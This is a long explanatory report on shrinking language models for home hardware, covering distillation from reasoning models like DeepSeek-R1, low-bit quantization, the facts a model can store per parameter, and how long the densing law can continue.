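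DeepSeek's R1 made text-only distillation popular in January 2025. R1 has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek first trained it on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. DeepSeek then collected the model's better answers, fine-tuned on them along with other material, and ran a second round of reinforcement learning. Raschka explains in the newsletter *Ahead of AI* that DeepSeek reused the fine-tuning examples to train much smaller Qwen and Llama models. The roughly 800,000 examples contain about 4 billion tokens, by Epoch AI's estimate. The Qwen2.5 models had already been trained on up to 18 trillion tokens, so the examples added about 0.02%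 to their training data.

| Model | Parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

AIME is a hard mathematics competition for American school students, and MATH is a broader and easier set of competition problems. The 32-billion-parameter student model kept most of R1's ability on AIME, MATH and GPQA Diamond with about a twentieth of the parameters. The smallest student model kept much less, and on GPQA Diamond it scored not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

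DeepSeek also tried reinforcement learning directly on Qwen2.5-32B, without a teacher, and the distilled version of the same model performed better. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) repeated the comparison with a tiny training set. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on R1's solutions to the 920 AIME problems set between 1983 and 2023, and this again worked better than reinforcement learning. Because 920 worked examples are too few to teach competition mathematics from scratch, the base model must have learned most of the mathematics in pretraining, and the examples taught it to use that knowledge more effectively. This matters for the question of a ceiling because a method that brings out what is already in the parameters will stop producing gains once nothing is left to bring out.

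Distillation also takes relatively little computing time if a developer already has a good teacher. Alibaba put its largest Qwen3 models through four stages of training after pretraining, but it mostly trained the small ones on the teacher's probabilities instead. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) says this took a tenth of the computing time of the four stages and produced better scores. In the learning curves in *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters began at 10% on AIME. After 150 training steps, it had reached about 25% with reinforcement learning and over 41% with a form of distillation from an 8-billion-parameter teacher. Reinforcement learning typically tells the student only whether its final answer was right, whereas a teacher can correct it at every token. These comparisons leave out the computing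 time used to train the teacher.

### Where a stronger teacher stops helping

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, tested the limits of distillation with probabilities. The team, most of it at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens. It then fitted a formula that predicts the student's loss to within about 1%:

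L_student = L_teacher + M × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

N is the number of parameters in the student and D the number of tokens it trains on. M measures how hard the teacher is to imitate:

M = L_teacher^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_teacher ÷ (d₁ × L_alone))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L_alone is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same amount of text, and the remaining symbols are fitted constants. A better teacher has a lower loss, which reduces the student's loss through the first term, but M rises because a better teacher is harder to match. If the student is a much weaker learner than the teacher, the rise in M eventually outweighs that reduction, and a stronger teacher then produces a worse student, an effect called the capacity gap. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that the student's size determines the best size of teacher. But in the Apple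 experiments, teachers of different sizes with the same loss produced equally good students, so the teacher's size did not matter in itself.

According to the formula, distillation gets a student to the limit for its size sooner but doesn't raise that limit. Given enough text and compute, ordinary training always caught up. It takes longer to catch up for larger students, so a developer with plenty of text gains less from distilling a phone-sized model than from distilling one for a gaming card. If the developer must first train a teacher and has only one student to teach, ordinary training is the better choice. These results are for loss on web text, with teachers small enough to fit on a home computer, and may not carry over to distillation that uses written reasoning from a model like R1.

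There is separate evidence of a gap in written reasoning. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, fine-tuned ten Qwen and Llama models on solutions to the same 7,500 mathematics problems. One set contained long solutions, with the false starts and revisions typical of reasoning models, and another contained short ones. The table gives the Qwen students' average scores on five mathematics tests.

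| Student | After long solutions | After short solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 59.2 | 54.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 |

Students with up to 3 billion parameters did better when trained on short solutions, while those with 7 billion or more did better with long ones, and the 32-billion-parameter student gained almost 14 points. The smallest students also learned more from a 3-billion-parameter teacher than from a 72-billion-parameter one. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?*, a 2026 paper, reviews later work with similar findings, including sharp losses in small students trained on even a little long reasoning.

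It is less clear that size alone causes the difficulty. A 1.5-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics had a much smaller gap than the general model of the same size, so missing knowledge seems to be part of the cause. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on a mixture of one part long solutions to four parts short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than with either kind alone. DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter student scored 83.9% on MATH after training on R1's long reasoning, though it had over a hundred times as many examples and a different starting point. In any case, the difficulty concerns models for phones, since a gaming card can run students well above the size at which long reasoning starts to help.

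### Does imitation carry over to new tasks?

A student model can copy the style of good reasoning without the substance. Li and colleagues found that the words whose likelihood changed most after fine-tuning were ones such as "wait" and "But". The gain can still be real, since a model that stops to check its work may well catch more mistakes. But the finding fits the idea that a student mostly learns a way of working, which will help less where it lacks the relevant knowledge.

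Very narrow skills can transfer completely. In *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation*, a student with 0.6 billion parameters overtook its 8-billion-parameter teacher on Knights and Knaves, a type of logic puzzle in which some speakers always lie. That doesn't make the student a better model in general.

Epoch AI calls the evidence on broader abilities patchy. Distillation from R1 was equivalent to increasing pretraining compute by several orders of magnitude when measured on MATH, but only several-fold when measured on GPQA Diamond. This difference suggests that the gains depend heavily on the test. OpenAI's "mini" models, which are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, come close to them in everyday use. People who compared answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. The mini models do worse on tasks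 that require a lot of factual recall. Epoch AI would be surprised if a model a hundredth the size of its teacher kept the teacher's full range of abilities.

None of these results shows how well a student performs on a task unlike anything in its training. Such evidence would matter most for forecasting dangerous capabilities, because developers don't usually publish a teacher's worked solutions for making a weapon. The safest reading is that distillation generalizes well within a field where the student has both examples and background knowledge, and that its benefits elsewhere are uncertain.

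### Do small models need ever larger teachers?

The scaling laws suggest that a small model's progress need not stop soon after the frontier's, as it would if the model could improve only by copying a bigger one. Busbridge and colleagues calculated the best teacher for a given student when the compute budget covers everything, including training and running the teacher. As the budget grows, the best teacher grows only until it is slightly larger than the student, because running a huge teacher over all the training text takes too much compute. Beyond that point, extra compute is better used to train the teacher for longer.

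Nathan Lambert, who works on training open models, reports in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected model. He says the builders of two leading open collections of reasoning examples had great difficulty switching to the strongest models as teachers. He also thinks distillation is losing importance. Developers use perhaps a million examples from a teacher to start teaching a behaviour, followed by long rounds of filtering and reinforcement learning, which now account for more of the final performance. A frontier teacher helps most when developers train a model in a field where the leading companies are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

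Companies that rely on other companies' models as teachers are in a weaker position. *Keeping up with the GPTs* examines whether developers with a tenth of the frontier companies' compute, including many Chinese and open-weight developers, can make up the difference. They could invent better methods, copy other people's, or train on the leaders' outputs. Epoch AI doubts that the first two favour the smaller companies, since the leaders have more compute for experiments and can copy as well. Training on the leaders' outputs does favour them. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company MiniMax of collecting at least 10 million exchanges with its model Claude, which Epoch AI estimates could amount to 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that training on outputs could cut the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range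 of abilities, but probably not tenfold.

Distillation also can't move a developer ahead of the company whose model it distils. The developer has to wait for that model, and loses access if the company keeps it private or restricts its use. The developer also still needs to do its own reinforcement learning for its model to reason well across many kinds of task. But makers of small models would still have models to distil from if new frontier models were withheld, because R1 and its successors are free to download. Lambert suggests that open models may be easier to distil from than closed ones, because a developer can modify and experiment with them freely.

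## How far can a model's weights be compressed?

Better data and distillation increase a model's ability per parameter. Quantization rounds each parameter so that it takes up less memory, and how far a model can be compressed this way depends on how much rounding is possible before its performance drops.

### Rounding four weights

Suppose a model contains the weights 0.062, −0.031, 0.008 and −0.140. A common 4-bit scheme stores each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7, then multiplies that number by a shared scale to recover the approximate weight. The scale is the largest absolute value among the weights divided by 7, here 0.140 / 7 = 0.020.

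| Original weight | Divided by scale | Stored number | Value the model uses | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.062 | 3.1 | 3 | 0.060 | −0.002 |
| −0.031 | −1.55 | −2 | −0.040 | −0.009 |
| 0.008 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | −0.008 |
| −0.140 | −7 | −7 | −0.140 | 0 |

One unusually large weight makes the rounding steps coarser for every weight that shares its scale, so quantizers divide the weights into small blocks, each with its own scale. Storing a 16-bit scale for every 64 weights adds a quarter of a bit per weight, so 4-bit weights take up 4.25 bits each.

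This scheme would turn all but the largest weight into zero if it had only the levels −1, 0 and 1 (about 1.6 bits per weight). *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026) avoids this at very low precision by using the average size of the weights as the scale. The four weights then become 0.060, −0.060, 0 and −0.060, and the largest loses more than half its size. Even with the best possible scale, errors grow quickly as the number of levels falls. For weights that follow a bell curve, *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) puts the squared error at 4% of the weights' variance with 3 bits, 15% with 2 bits and 19% with three levels.

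Anyone who has downloaded a model can round its weights after training. GPTQ, a widely used method, rounds one column of a weight matrix at a time and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for the error. A developer can also account for rounding during training, which takes extra computation. The model makes its predictions with rounded weights while training adjusts a full-precision copy, so it learns to work with the rounded values. Some developers now publish models in low-bit form, and Maskey and colleagues point to Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 as part of a trend towards 4-bit formats. These models are already compressed when users download them, so users can't get the same saving again by rounding the weights themselves.

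Quantization raises capability per gigabyte, but not capability per parameter. Malandrino (2026), in *Tetra*, compared the 16-bit version of Qwen3-14B with Alibaba's own 4-bit version. The file shrank from 29.5 GB, too much for a 24 GB card, to 10 GB, and the MMLU score fell from 78.9% to 78.1%. The model still has 14 billion parameters, so its capability per parameter fell slightly. Home users care more about file size, because it determines which machines can run the model. It also affects speed, since the computer reads the weights from memory for every token. When both versions ran on the same card, the 4-bit version produced 78 tokens per second and the original 26.

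### Do heavily trained models suffer more?

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 small models, rounded them to various precisions and fitted a formula for the loss that rounding after training adds:

added loss = C × (D^γ₁ ÷ N^γ₂) × e^(−P ÷ γ₃)

D and N are again the numbers of training tokens and parameters, P is the number of bits per weight after rounding, and the other symbols are fitted constants. Each bit removed per weight multiplies the damage by the same factor. Because γ₁ and γ₂ are similar, the damage also grows with the number of training tokens per parameter. Past a certain point, more training made the rounded model worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into the weights, so rounding them destroys more of it.

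*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) found the same pattern, with the largest losses in small or long-trained models. *LLMs as Noisy Channels* derives a similar reversal from information theory, and its formula correctly predicted the behaviour of a model nearly twice as large as those it was fitted to. If these results hold for home-sized models, a developer can't get the full benefit of both overtraining and quantization.

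In *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025) argue that earlier studies mistook an effect of the learning-rate schedule for an effect of data. They rounded the weights in hundreds of training snapshots of open models with up to 32 billion parameters. In SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, the rounding error stayed almost flat for trillions of tokens and jumped only when the developers lowered the learning rate at the end. In a controlled test, models trained on 10 to 100 billion tokens had about the same error after this final phase. Rofin and colleagues found that the same phase made models fragile under fine-tuning.

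The dispute isn't settled. *Scaling Law for Quantization-Aware Training* (2025) found that the error from rounding to 4 bits grows with the number of training tokens even when rounding is part of the training, though its models had under a billion parameters and it rounded the intermediate results of the computation as well as the weights. Training on more data per parameter probably does make rounding somewhat more harmful, but developers can limit the damage. Catalan-Tatjer and colleagues found, for example, that averaging several versions of a model made it more robust to rounding.

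### From 8 bits down to one

Compressing a model's weights to 8 bits causes almost no loss in performance, and compressing them to 4 bits causes only a small loss on ordinary tests. In Malandrino's comparison, 4-bit Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost 2.0, 1.3 and 0.8 points on MMLU, respectively. Below 4 bits, small models deteriorate abruptly. Sukthanker and Cameron tested compressed files of Qwen3-1.7B that hobbyists commonly download. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the original model scored 91.2%, the 4-bit file 90.8%, the 3-bit file 84.3% and the largest of the 2-bit files 41.9%.

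These labels understate the real size, as with the 4-bit file of Qwen3.8-27B. That "2-bit" file takes 3.6 bits per parameter. The next table gives the actual figures, along with scores on the harder AIME problems.

| Version | Actual bits per parameter | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 41.4% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Common 2-bit file (Q2_K) | 3.1–3.6 | 0.1% | 45.6% | 63.0% |
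| Smallest common 2-bit file (UD-IQ2_XXS) | 2.4–2.8 | 0.0% | 1.0% | 26.7% |
| Ternary Bonsai (three levels) | 2.1–2.2 | 1.4% | 24.4% | not tested |
| ThinkBit | 2.0–2.4 | 12.3% | 46.9% | 57.7% |
| 1-bit Bonsai | 1.1–1.2 | 0.7% | 12.6% | not tested |

PrismML's Ternary Bonsai needs only 1.6 bits per weight in theory, but its file stores each weight in a 2-bit slot and adds the scales. ThinkBit, Sukthanker and Cameron's own method, gives more bits to sensitive layers, searches block by block for good whole-number values for the weights, and retunes the scales. It then trains the model while rounding its weights, using one to two billion tokens, many of them from complete worked solutions. For the 8-billion-parameter model, this raised the score from 1% to 47% in a file smaller than the smallest common one. The method can therefore matter more than the number of bits. But even the best 2-bit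 version of that model scores 24 points below the original. The loss shrinks as models get larger, from 29 points for the smallest to 16 for the largest.

### Spending 16 GB

A 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits and a 64-billion-parameter model at 2 bits both take 16 GB, leaving out the scales. Maskey and colleagues fitted a formula, in a form that Kumar and colleagues had proposed, for how many full-precision parameters would do as well as N rounded ones:

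effective parameters = N × (1 − e^(−P ÷ γ))

For the rounding method that worked best, γ is about 3.32. The formula assumes that rounding happens during training and that every model trains on the same amount of text.

| Bits per weight | Parameters that fit in 16 GB | Effective parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 8 billion | 7.9 billion |
| 4 | 32 billion | 22.4 billion |
| 2 | 64 billion | 29.0 billion |
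| 1 | 128 billion | 33.3 billion |

By this estimate, the 64-billion-parameter model has about 30% more effective parameters. But the formula comes from models with at most 3.9 billion parameters, so applying it to 64 billion is a long extrapolation.

Maskey and colleagues also trained three larger models that each take up about 7.8 GB. The one with 4 billion parameters at 16 bits scored 33% on MMLU, the one with 12 billion at 4 bits scored 51%, and the one with 31 billion at 1 bit scored 52%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the scores were 28%, 49% and 45%. Nearly all the improvement came from going from 16 bits to 4. The comparison also favoured the 1-bit model, because all three were trained on 150 billion tokens, so the largest used nearly eight times as much training compute as the smallest. Even so, the 1-bit model was trained on only about five tokens per parameter,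 compared with hundreds for most home-sized models, and lightly trained models may tolerate rounding best.

The results are closer when an existing model's weights are rounded. Malandrino compared Qwen3-8B at 2.7 bits per weight with the 4-bit version of Qwen3-4B, both at about 2.7 GB. The larger model scored 1.4 points higher on MMLU, and the two were statistically tied on GSM8K. Qwen3-14B at 2.7 bits scored 1.9 points higher than the 4-bit Qwen3-8B on MMLU, and they were also statistically tied on GSM8K.

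For harder mathematics, even 4 bits may be too few. In *Not All Bits Are Equal*, Kim, Ewer and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3 models under about 1,700 combinations of model size, precision and reasoning length. On the 2025 AIME problems, the 32-billion-parameter model at 4 bits (18 GB) did worse than the 14-billion-parameter model at 8 bits (15.5 GB). On GPQA Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge, 4 bits was generally the best use of memory. Part of the AIME result may be specific to the larger model, since *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) found that Qwen3-32B performs much worse under plain 4-bit rounding.

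With 16 GB and weights rounded after training, I expect the 64-billion-parameter model to recall slightly more facts but be no better at mathematics. Rounding the weights during training could give it a clearer lead, but a developer would have to pay for that training.

### What goes first

Long reasoning is among the first abilities to degrade when a model is compressed. ThinkBit's version of Qwen3-1.7B lost 5 points on average across seven short tests, but 18 on competition mathematics and 29 on AIME. *A Target-Centric Survey of Quantization-Aware Training* (2026) explains that small errors can accumulate from token to token. Often the compressed model doesn't finish its solution. The original Qwen3-1.7B completed 99% of its solutions to the competition problems, while the common 2-bit versions completed about half. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that low-bit models also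 write longer solutions to problems that the original can already solve, which offsets some of the time and memory that quantization saves.

Average scores can hide changes in how a compressed model reasons. *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined more than 30,000 outputs from five models and found that accuracy never fell by more than 3.1 points, although the reasoning behind the answers changed considerably.

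Compression can also do more damage when inputs are long. *Does quantization affect models' performance on long-context tasks?* (Mekala, Atmakuru and colleagues, 2025) tested five Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Across all tasks, 8-bit methods lowered performance by less than 1% on average and 4-bit methods by 2–7%. When the models had to find short items hidden in 128,000 tokens of text, 4-bit methods lowered performance by up to 23% on average. One method reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1 70B by 59% on a multilingual version of this task but did not reduce that of the similarly sized Qwen-2.5 72B. Losses were larger in languages other than English.

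The evidence doesn't show that compression removes rare facts first. Mekala and colleagues had the models write short biographies and checked the claims. At 4 bits, factual accuracy fell by only about 1–2%, and it fell most for the best-known people. The models got little right about obscure people even before compression, so their accuracy had little room to fall, and rare facts may still be more fragile. *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* (2026), a study of factual recall, describes models plainly rounded to 2 bits as typically unusable, so which facts they lose first hardly matters.

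### What is left to gain

Pruning, which deletes weights instead of rounding them, adds little further compression. If a developer deletes half of a 4-bit model's weights in scattered places, the file still needs one bit per position to mark which ones remain, so the average falls only from 4 bits per weight to 3. Deleting whole layers avoids this overhead but removes useful weights along with useless ones. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which quantization preserved a model's trustworthiness better than pruning for the same gain in efficiency. In the paper's own tests, a model's uncertainty best distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones at 4 bits.

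Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 cuts the memory needed for weights by a factor of four, and most people who run models at home already have that saving. Going from 4 bits to 2 would halve the memory again, and going from 4 bits to 1 would cut it by a factor of four. A separately stored weight can't take less than one bit.

The gain in ability would be smaller than the saving in memory. Maskey and colleagues' formula implies that going from 16 bits per weight to 4 multiplied the effective parameters that fit in 16 GB by 2.8, while going from 4 to 1 would multiply them by only 1.5. Better training produces the same 1.5-fold gain in about two months at the densing law's pace.

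## How much can a fixed number of parameters hold?

Rounding offers little further gain, so progress on home machines depends mainly on how much developers can train into a given number of parameters. A density ceiling must exist, because 32 billion parameters at 4 bits each allow only 2^(128 billion) different models of any one design, and one of them is the best on any given test. Nobody knows how good that model is, though researchers have come much closer to an answer for facts, which they can count, than for skills.

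### Counting stored facts

Measuring how much a model has learned from real text is hard because nobody knows how much information the text contains. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, avoided this problem by training models on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a birth date, a birthplace, a university, a subject, an employer and a place of work, nearly all chosen at random, and wrote a short biography. Each person added about 47.6 bits of information, not counting the name, which a model could learn only by storing it. They trained models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters on up to 10 million of these people, then calculated how much information each model had stored from its loss on the words that carried the facts.

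Models trained on each fact 1,000 times stored about 2 bits per parameter, and none exceeded 2.3. A model's depth, width and design made little difference. Models trained on each fact only 100 times stored about 1 bit per parameter. After fine-tuning, the models could also answer questions about the people in the biographies, so they could do more than reproduce the text.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters on random tokens instead of text. Each sequence had 64 tokens picked at random from 2,048, so it carried 704 bits, or 11 per token. They measured memorization as the number of bits saved by using the model's predictions to encode the same sequences. As they added sequences, the total rose until it levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Training at 32 bits per parameter instead of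 16 raised the average amount memorized only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

These are measurements of what training achieves, so a better method might store more. Taken at face value, they give a 32-billion-parameter model the following room for facts:

32 billion × 2 bits ÷ 8 = 8 GB

32 billion × 3.6 bits ÷ 8 = 14.4 GB

Allen-Zhu and Li guess that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, or 1.75 GB. If they are right, a model that fits on a gaming graphics card could hold more than four times that much.

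Storing parameters at low precision reduces how much a model can hold. Allen-Zhu and Li found that rounding the parameters of a model filled to capacity with facts to 8 bits did not reduce its capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits per parameter. At that rate, a 16 GB file of 32 billion 4-bit parameters holds 2.8 GB of facts, while a 16 GB file of 16 billion 8-bit parameters holds 4 GB. Mekala and colleagues measured a much smaller loss at 4 bits, probably because their models knew mostly well-known facts, whereas Allen-Zhu and Li had filled theirs to capacity. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried only one rounding method.

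Some theoretical results appear to allow far more storage, but they require parameters with many more bits than real ones have. Kajitsuka and Sato (2024), in *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers*, found that a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can memorize n sequences with a number of parameters that grows only about as fast as the square root of n. Storing n independent yes-or-no answers still takes n bits, however few parameters hold them. A thousand parameters can therefore hold a million such answers only if each has about a thousand bits, and real parameters have 16 or fewer.

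An experiment from October 2026 raised a similar hope. In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) searched for the smallest one-layer model that could learn a set of random facts perfectly. They tuned the training far more thoroughly than earlier teams and showed the model each fact up to 40,000 times. For 49,920 facts, the model needed just 4,617 parameters outside its vocabulary table, which stores a list of numbers for every token. But the table had a separate row for every person or place in the data and made up 99% of the model. When all parameters were counted, capacity levelled off at 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter, very close to Allen-Zhu and Li's figure.

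The limit applies to all the knowledge a model stores, so a developer who cares about one field can make room for it by leaving out others. In another of Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, seven-eighths of the training text was junk. After 100 encounters with each useful fact, the model had stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it would have without the junk. When the useful text began with a marker, much as a web page carries its site's name, the model stored half as much as it would have without the junk. A general-purpose home model will always lack many obscure facts, but 8 GB is a lot of room for the literature of a single science. The limit on facts therefore gives little reason to expect that a specialized model will lack knowledge of a dangerous subject.

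### Do newer models know more rare facts?

If models store a roughly fixed number of bits per parameter, better training shouldn't make a model of a given size much more knowledgeable. Bojie Li tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first published in April 2026 and since revised. The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of obscurity. One easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*, and a harder one is when National Pingtung University of Education was founded. Many of the hardest require the model to give a little-known computer scientist's research field and name one paper, system, institution or colleague. Li sorted the questions using six models, ordered from least to most knowledgeable. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it correctly and the second does not.

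In the revised version, Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open-weight models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. The score rises by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size, and size accounts for 91% of the variation. A 32-billion-parameter model should therefore score about 27 points lower than one with 1.6 trillion. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters predicted the score better than active parameters did, which suggests that facts are spread across all the experts.

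Li then added the release date to the formula:

score = b₀ + b₁ × log₁₀(N) + b₂ × months

If the densing law held for these questions, waiting 3.5 months would help as much as doubling a model's size. Doubling adds 0.149 × log₁₀(2), or about 0.045, so b₂, the monthly gain at a fixed size, should be about +0.0129. Among 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, it was +0.0013, with a 95% interval from −0.0004 to +0.0033. Over those 33 months, models of a given size gained about 4 points, compared with the 43 predicted by the densing law. Slow progress remains possible, since the upper end of the interval corresponds to density doubling about every 14 months.

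Li made the same calculation for four common tests, using scores that developers had published.

| Test | What it mainly measures | Models | Points gained per month at a fixed size |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | scientific reasoning | 30 | +1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro | harder exam questions | 25 | +0.82 |
| MMLU | exam questions | 30 | +0.58 |
| Li's questions | rare facts | 93 | +0.09 |
| SimpleQA | short factual questions | 10 | +0.03 |

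Models of a fixed size have improved faster on tests that depend more on reasoning. Leaked questions and tuning to popular tests may explain part of the rise in the first three rows. Ten models are too few to establish much about SimpleQA, but its result is consistent with Li's.

Sturgeon and Chan re-analysed the first version of Li's paper and flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong. A quarter of the questions about researchers used a name shared by at least two reasonably well-cited people. One question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

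They also found a flaw in the scoring. The first version subtracted a point for each wrong answer, so a small model that guessed freely could score below zero on a tier. According to the paper, these negative scores counted in full, but Li's code replaced them with zero. This raised the scores of models with under 1 billion parameters from about −0.39 to 0.05 and barely changed those of the largest models. Scores then seemed to rise more slowly with size than they did, so a high score implied an enormous model. Li had used the line to estimate undisclosed model sizes, and put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters. Correcting both problems gave about 1.5 trillion, a figure that Sturgeon and Chan don't trust either. Li's revision removes the penalty and 89 faulty questions, and gives 4.7 trillion with a 90% range of 1.5 to 15 trillion. The method is too imprecise to determine the size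 of a particular model.

The finding that there was no progress over time held up much better. Sturgeon and Chan refitted the trend with a separate baseline for each developer, and then for each model family. They also left out the reasoning versions of models, removed the open-weight models that Li had used to sort the questions, and scored the answers both ways. In every case the monthly trend stayed within 0.004 of zero.

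Refusals might have hidden some progress, because the revised scoring treats "I don't know" as a wrong answer and some newer models refuse far more often. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of the fifth-tier questions, compared with 15% for the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But the original scoring, which penalized guesses but not refusals, showed no upward trend either.

Li says the result falsifies the densing law. Sturgeon and Chan think it counts against the law only for rare facts, which the law was never meant to cover. The evidence better supports their narrower reading.

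It is less certain that a shortage of room is the reason. Developers increasingly filter their training text for educational value, which probably removes many pages about minor bridges and little-known researchers. Li also found that models recall a fact more often when text mentions that particular fact more often. They usually know a famous bridge's name but not the year it opened. A developer who wanted a small model to know these obscure facts could show it the relevant pages many more times, but the model would then learn something else less well.

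### Is there a similar limit for skills?

No comparable limit is known for skills. A model has to store the year a bridge opened separately because it can't derive the date from anything else it has stored. But a model that has learned long multiplication can multiply any pair of numbers without storing the answers. Li suggests that models use parameters to store facts, follow procedures and handle language. On this view, the densing law reflects more efficient use of parameters for procedures and language.

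Basareh and colleagues observed something similar on a very small scale. They made some of their random facts follow rules, such as "if A is B's sibling, then B is A's sibling". From 360 facts upwards, models could learn these sets with a smaller network than they needed for unrelated facts. This advantage appeared only when the team tuned the training process thoroughly. When they tuned just the two settings that earlier studies had adjusted, both kinds of facts needed networks of the same size. A model can therefore look full when its training has failed to find the compact solution, which makes it hard to infer a ceiling on skills from today's models.

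The closest thing to a general limit comes from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study. Its formula for a model's loss resembles the one behind the densing law, with an extra term:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because text is partly unpredictable. DeepMind's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. With unlimited training text, the last term disappears, and the loss can't fall below E + A ÷ N^α.

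| Parameters | Size term, A ÷ N^α | Loss with unlimited text |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 0.22 | 1.91 |
| 32 billion | 0.11 | 1.80 |
| 1.6 trillion | 0.03 | 1.72 |

If both models reached their floors, the largest would on average give each correct token about 8% more probability than the 32-billion-parameter one. That is a real advantage, but developers can't train on unlimited text. If the largest model trained on 15 trillion tokens, its loss would be about 1.80, the floor for 32 billion parameters. By this formula, a model with fewer than about 29 billion parameters could never match that loss, however long it trained.

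Training on more text alone could therefore shrink the 1.6-trillion-parameter model by a factor of 55 at most. At the densing law's pace, that reduction would take 20 months. In practice, the gains from more text would run out earlier, because even 100 trillion tokens would leave a 32-billion-parameter model at a loss of 1.85.

Better designs and better text can move the floor, because the constants describe one recipe and one collection of text. DeepMind fitted them to models with at most about 16 billion parameters, so the figure for 1.6 trillion parameters is a long extrapolation. Small changes in the constants have large effects. If an improved design raised α from 0.34 to 0.36 and changed nothing else, a model with 32 billion parameters would do as well as one with 133 billion under the old design.

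Loss is also a poor guide to skill. It gives every token equal weight, including the names and dates on a random web page, whereas a programming test depends on a much narrower set of predictions. A model that memorizes less trivia can have a higher loss on web text and still write better programs. Reinforcement learning, which accounts for much of the recent improvement in reasoning, doesn't train models to reduce this loss.

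The Chinchilla formula could be too optimistic in assuming that extra training text never does harm. If the reversal described in *LLMs as Noisy Channels* sets in first, a model might never reach the floor that the formula gives it.

### Five more years of halving

Simple arithmetic shows that the densing law can't continue for long. The largest open-weight model in Li's fit, DeepSeek V4 Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. If the size needed for its abilities halved every 3.5 months, five years would bring about 17 halvings, a reduction by a factor of roughly 145,000:

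1.6 trillion ÷ 145,000 ≈ 11 million parameters

A model with 11 million parameters is a tenth of the size of GPT-1. By the measurements above, it can store 3 to 5 MB of facts. Many current models have a vocabulary of around 150,000 tokens, and a table with 73 numbers for each token would use up all 11 million parameters. A network this small could not have anything like the general abilities of DeepSeek V4 Pro, although no theorem rules out its passing some particular reasoning test. The trend must therefore slow down within five years.

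The calculation doesn't show that it will slow down soon enough to matter for home computers. The next table shows how long it would take to fit the same abilities into models of various sizes, at the densing law's pace and at the fourfold yearly rate that the pair of Qwen base models suggested.

| Target size | Reduction | Halving every 3.5 months | Halving every 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion (gaming card) | 50-fold | 20 months | 34 months |
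| 4 billion (phone) | 400-fold | 30 months | 4.3 years |
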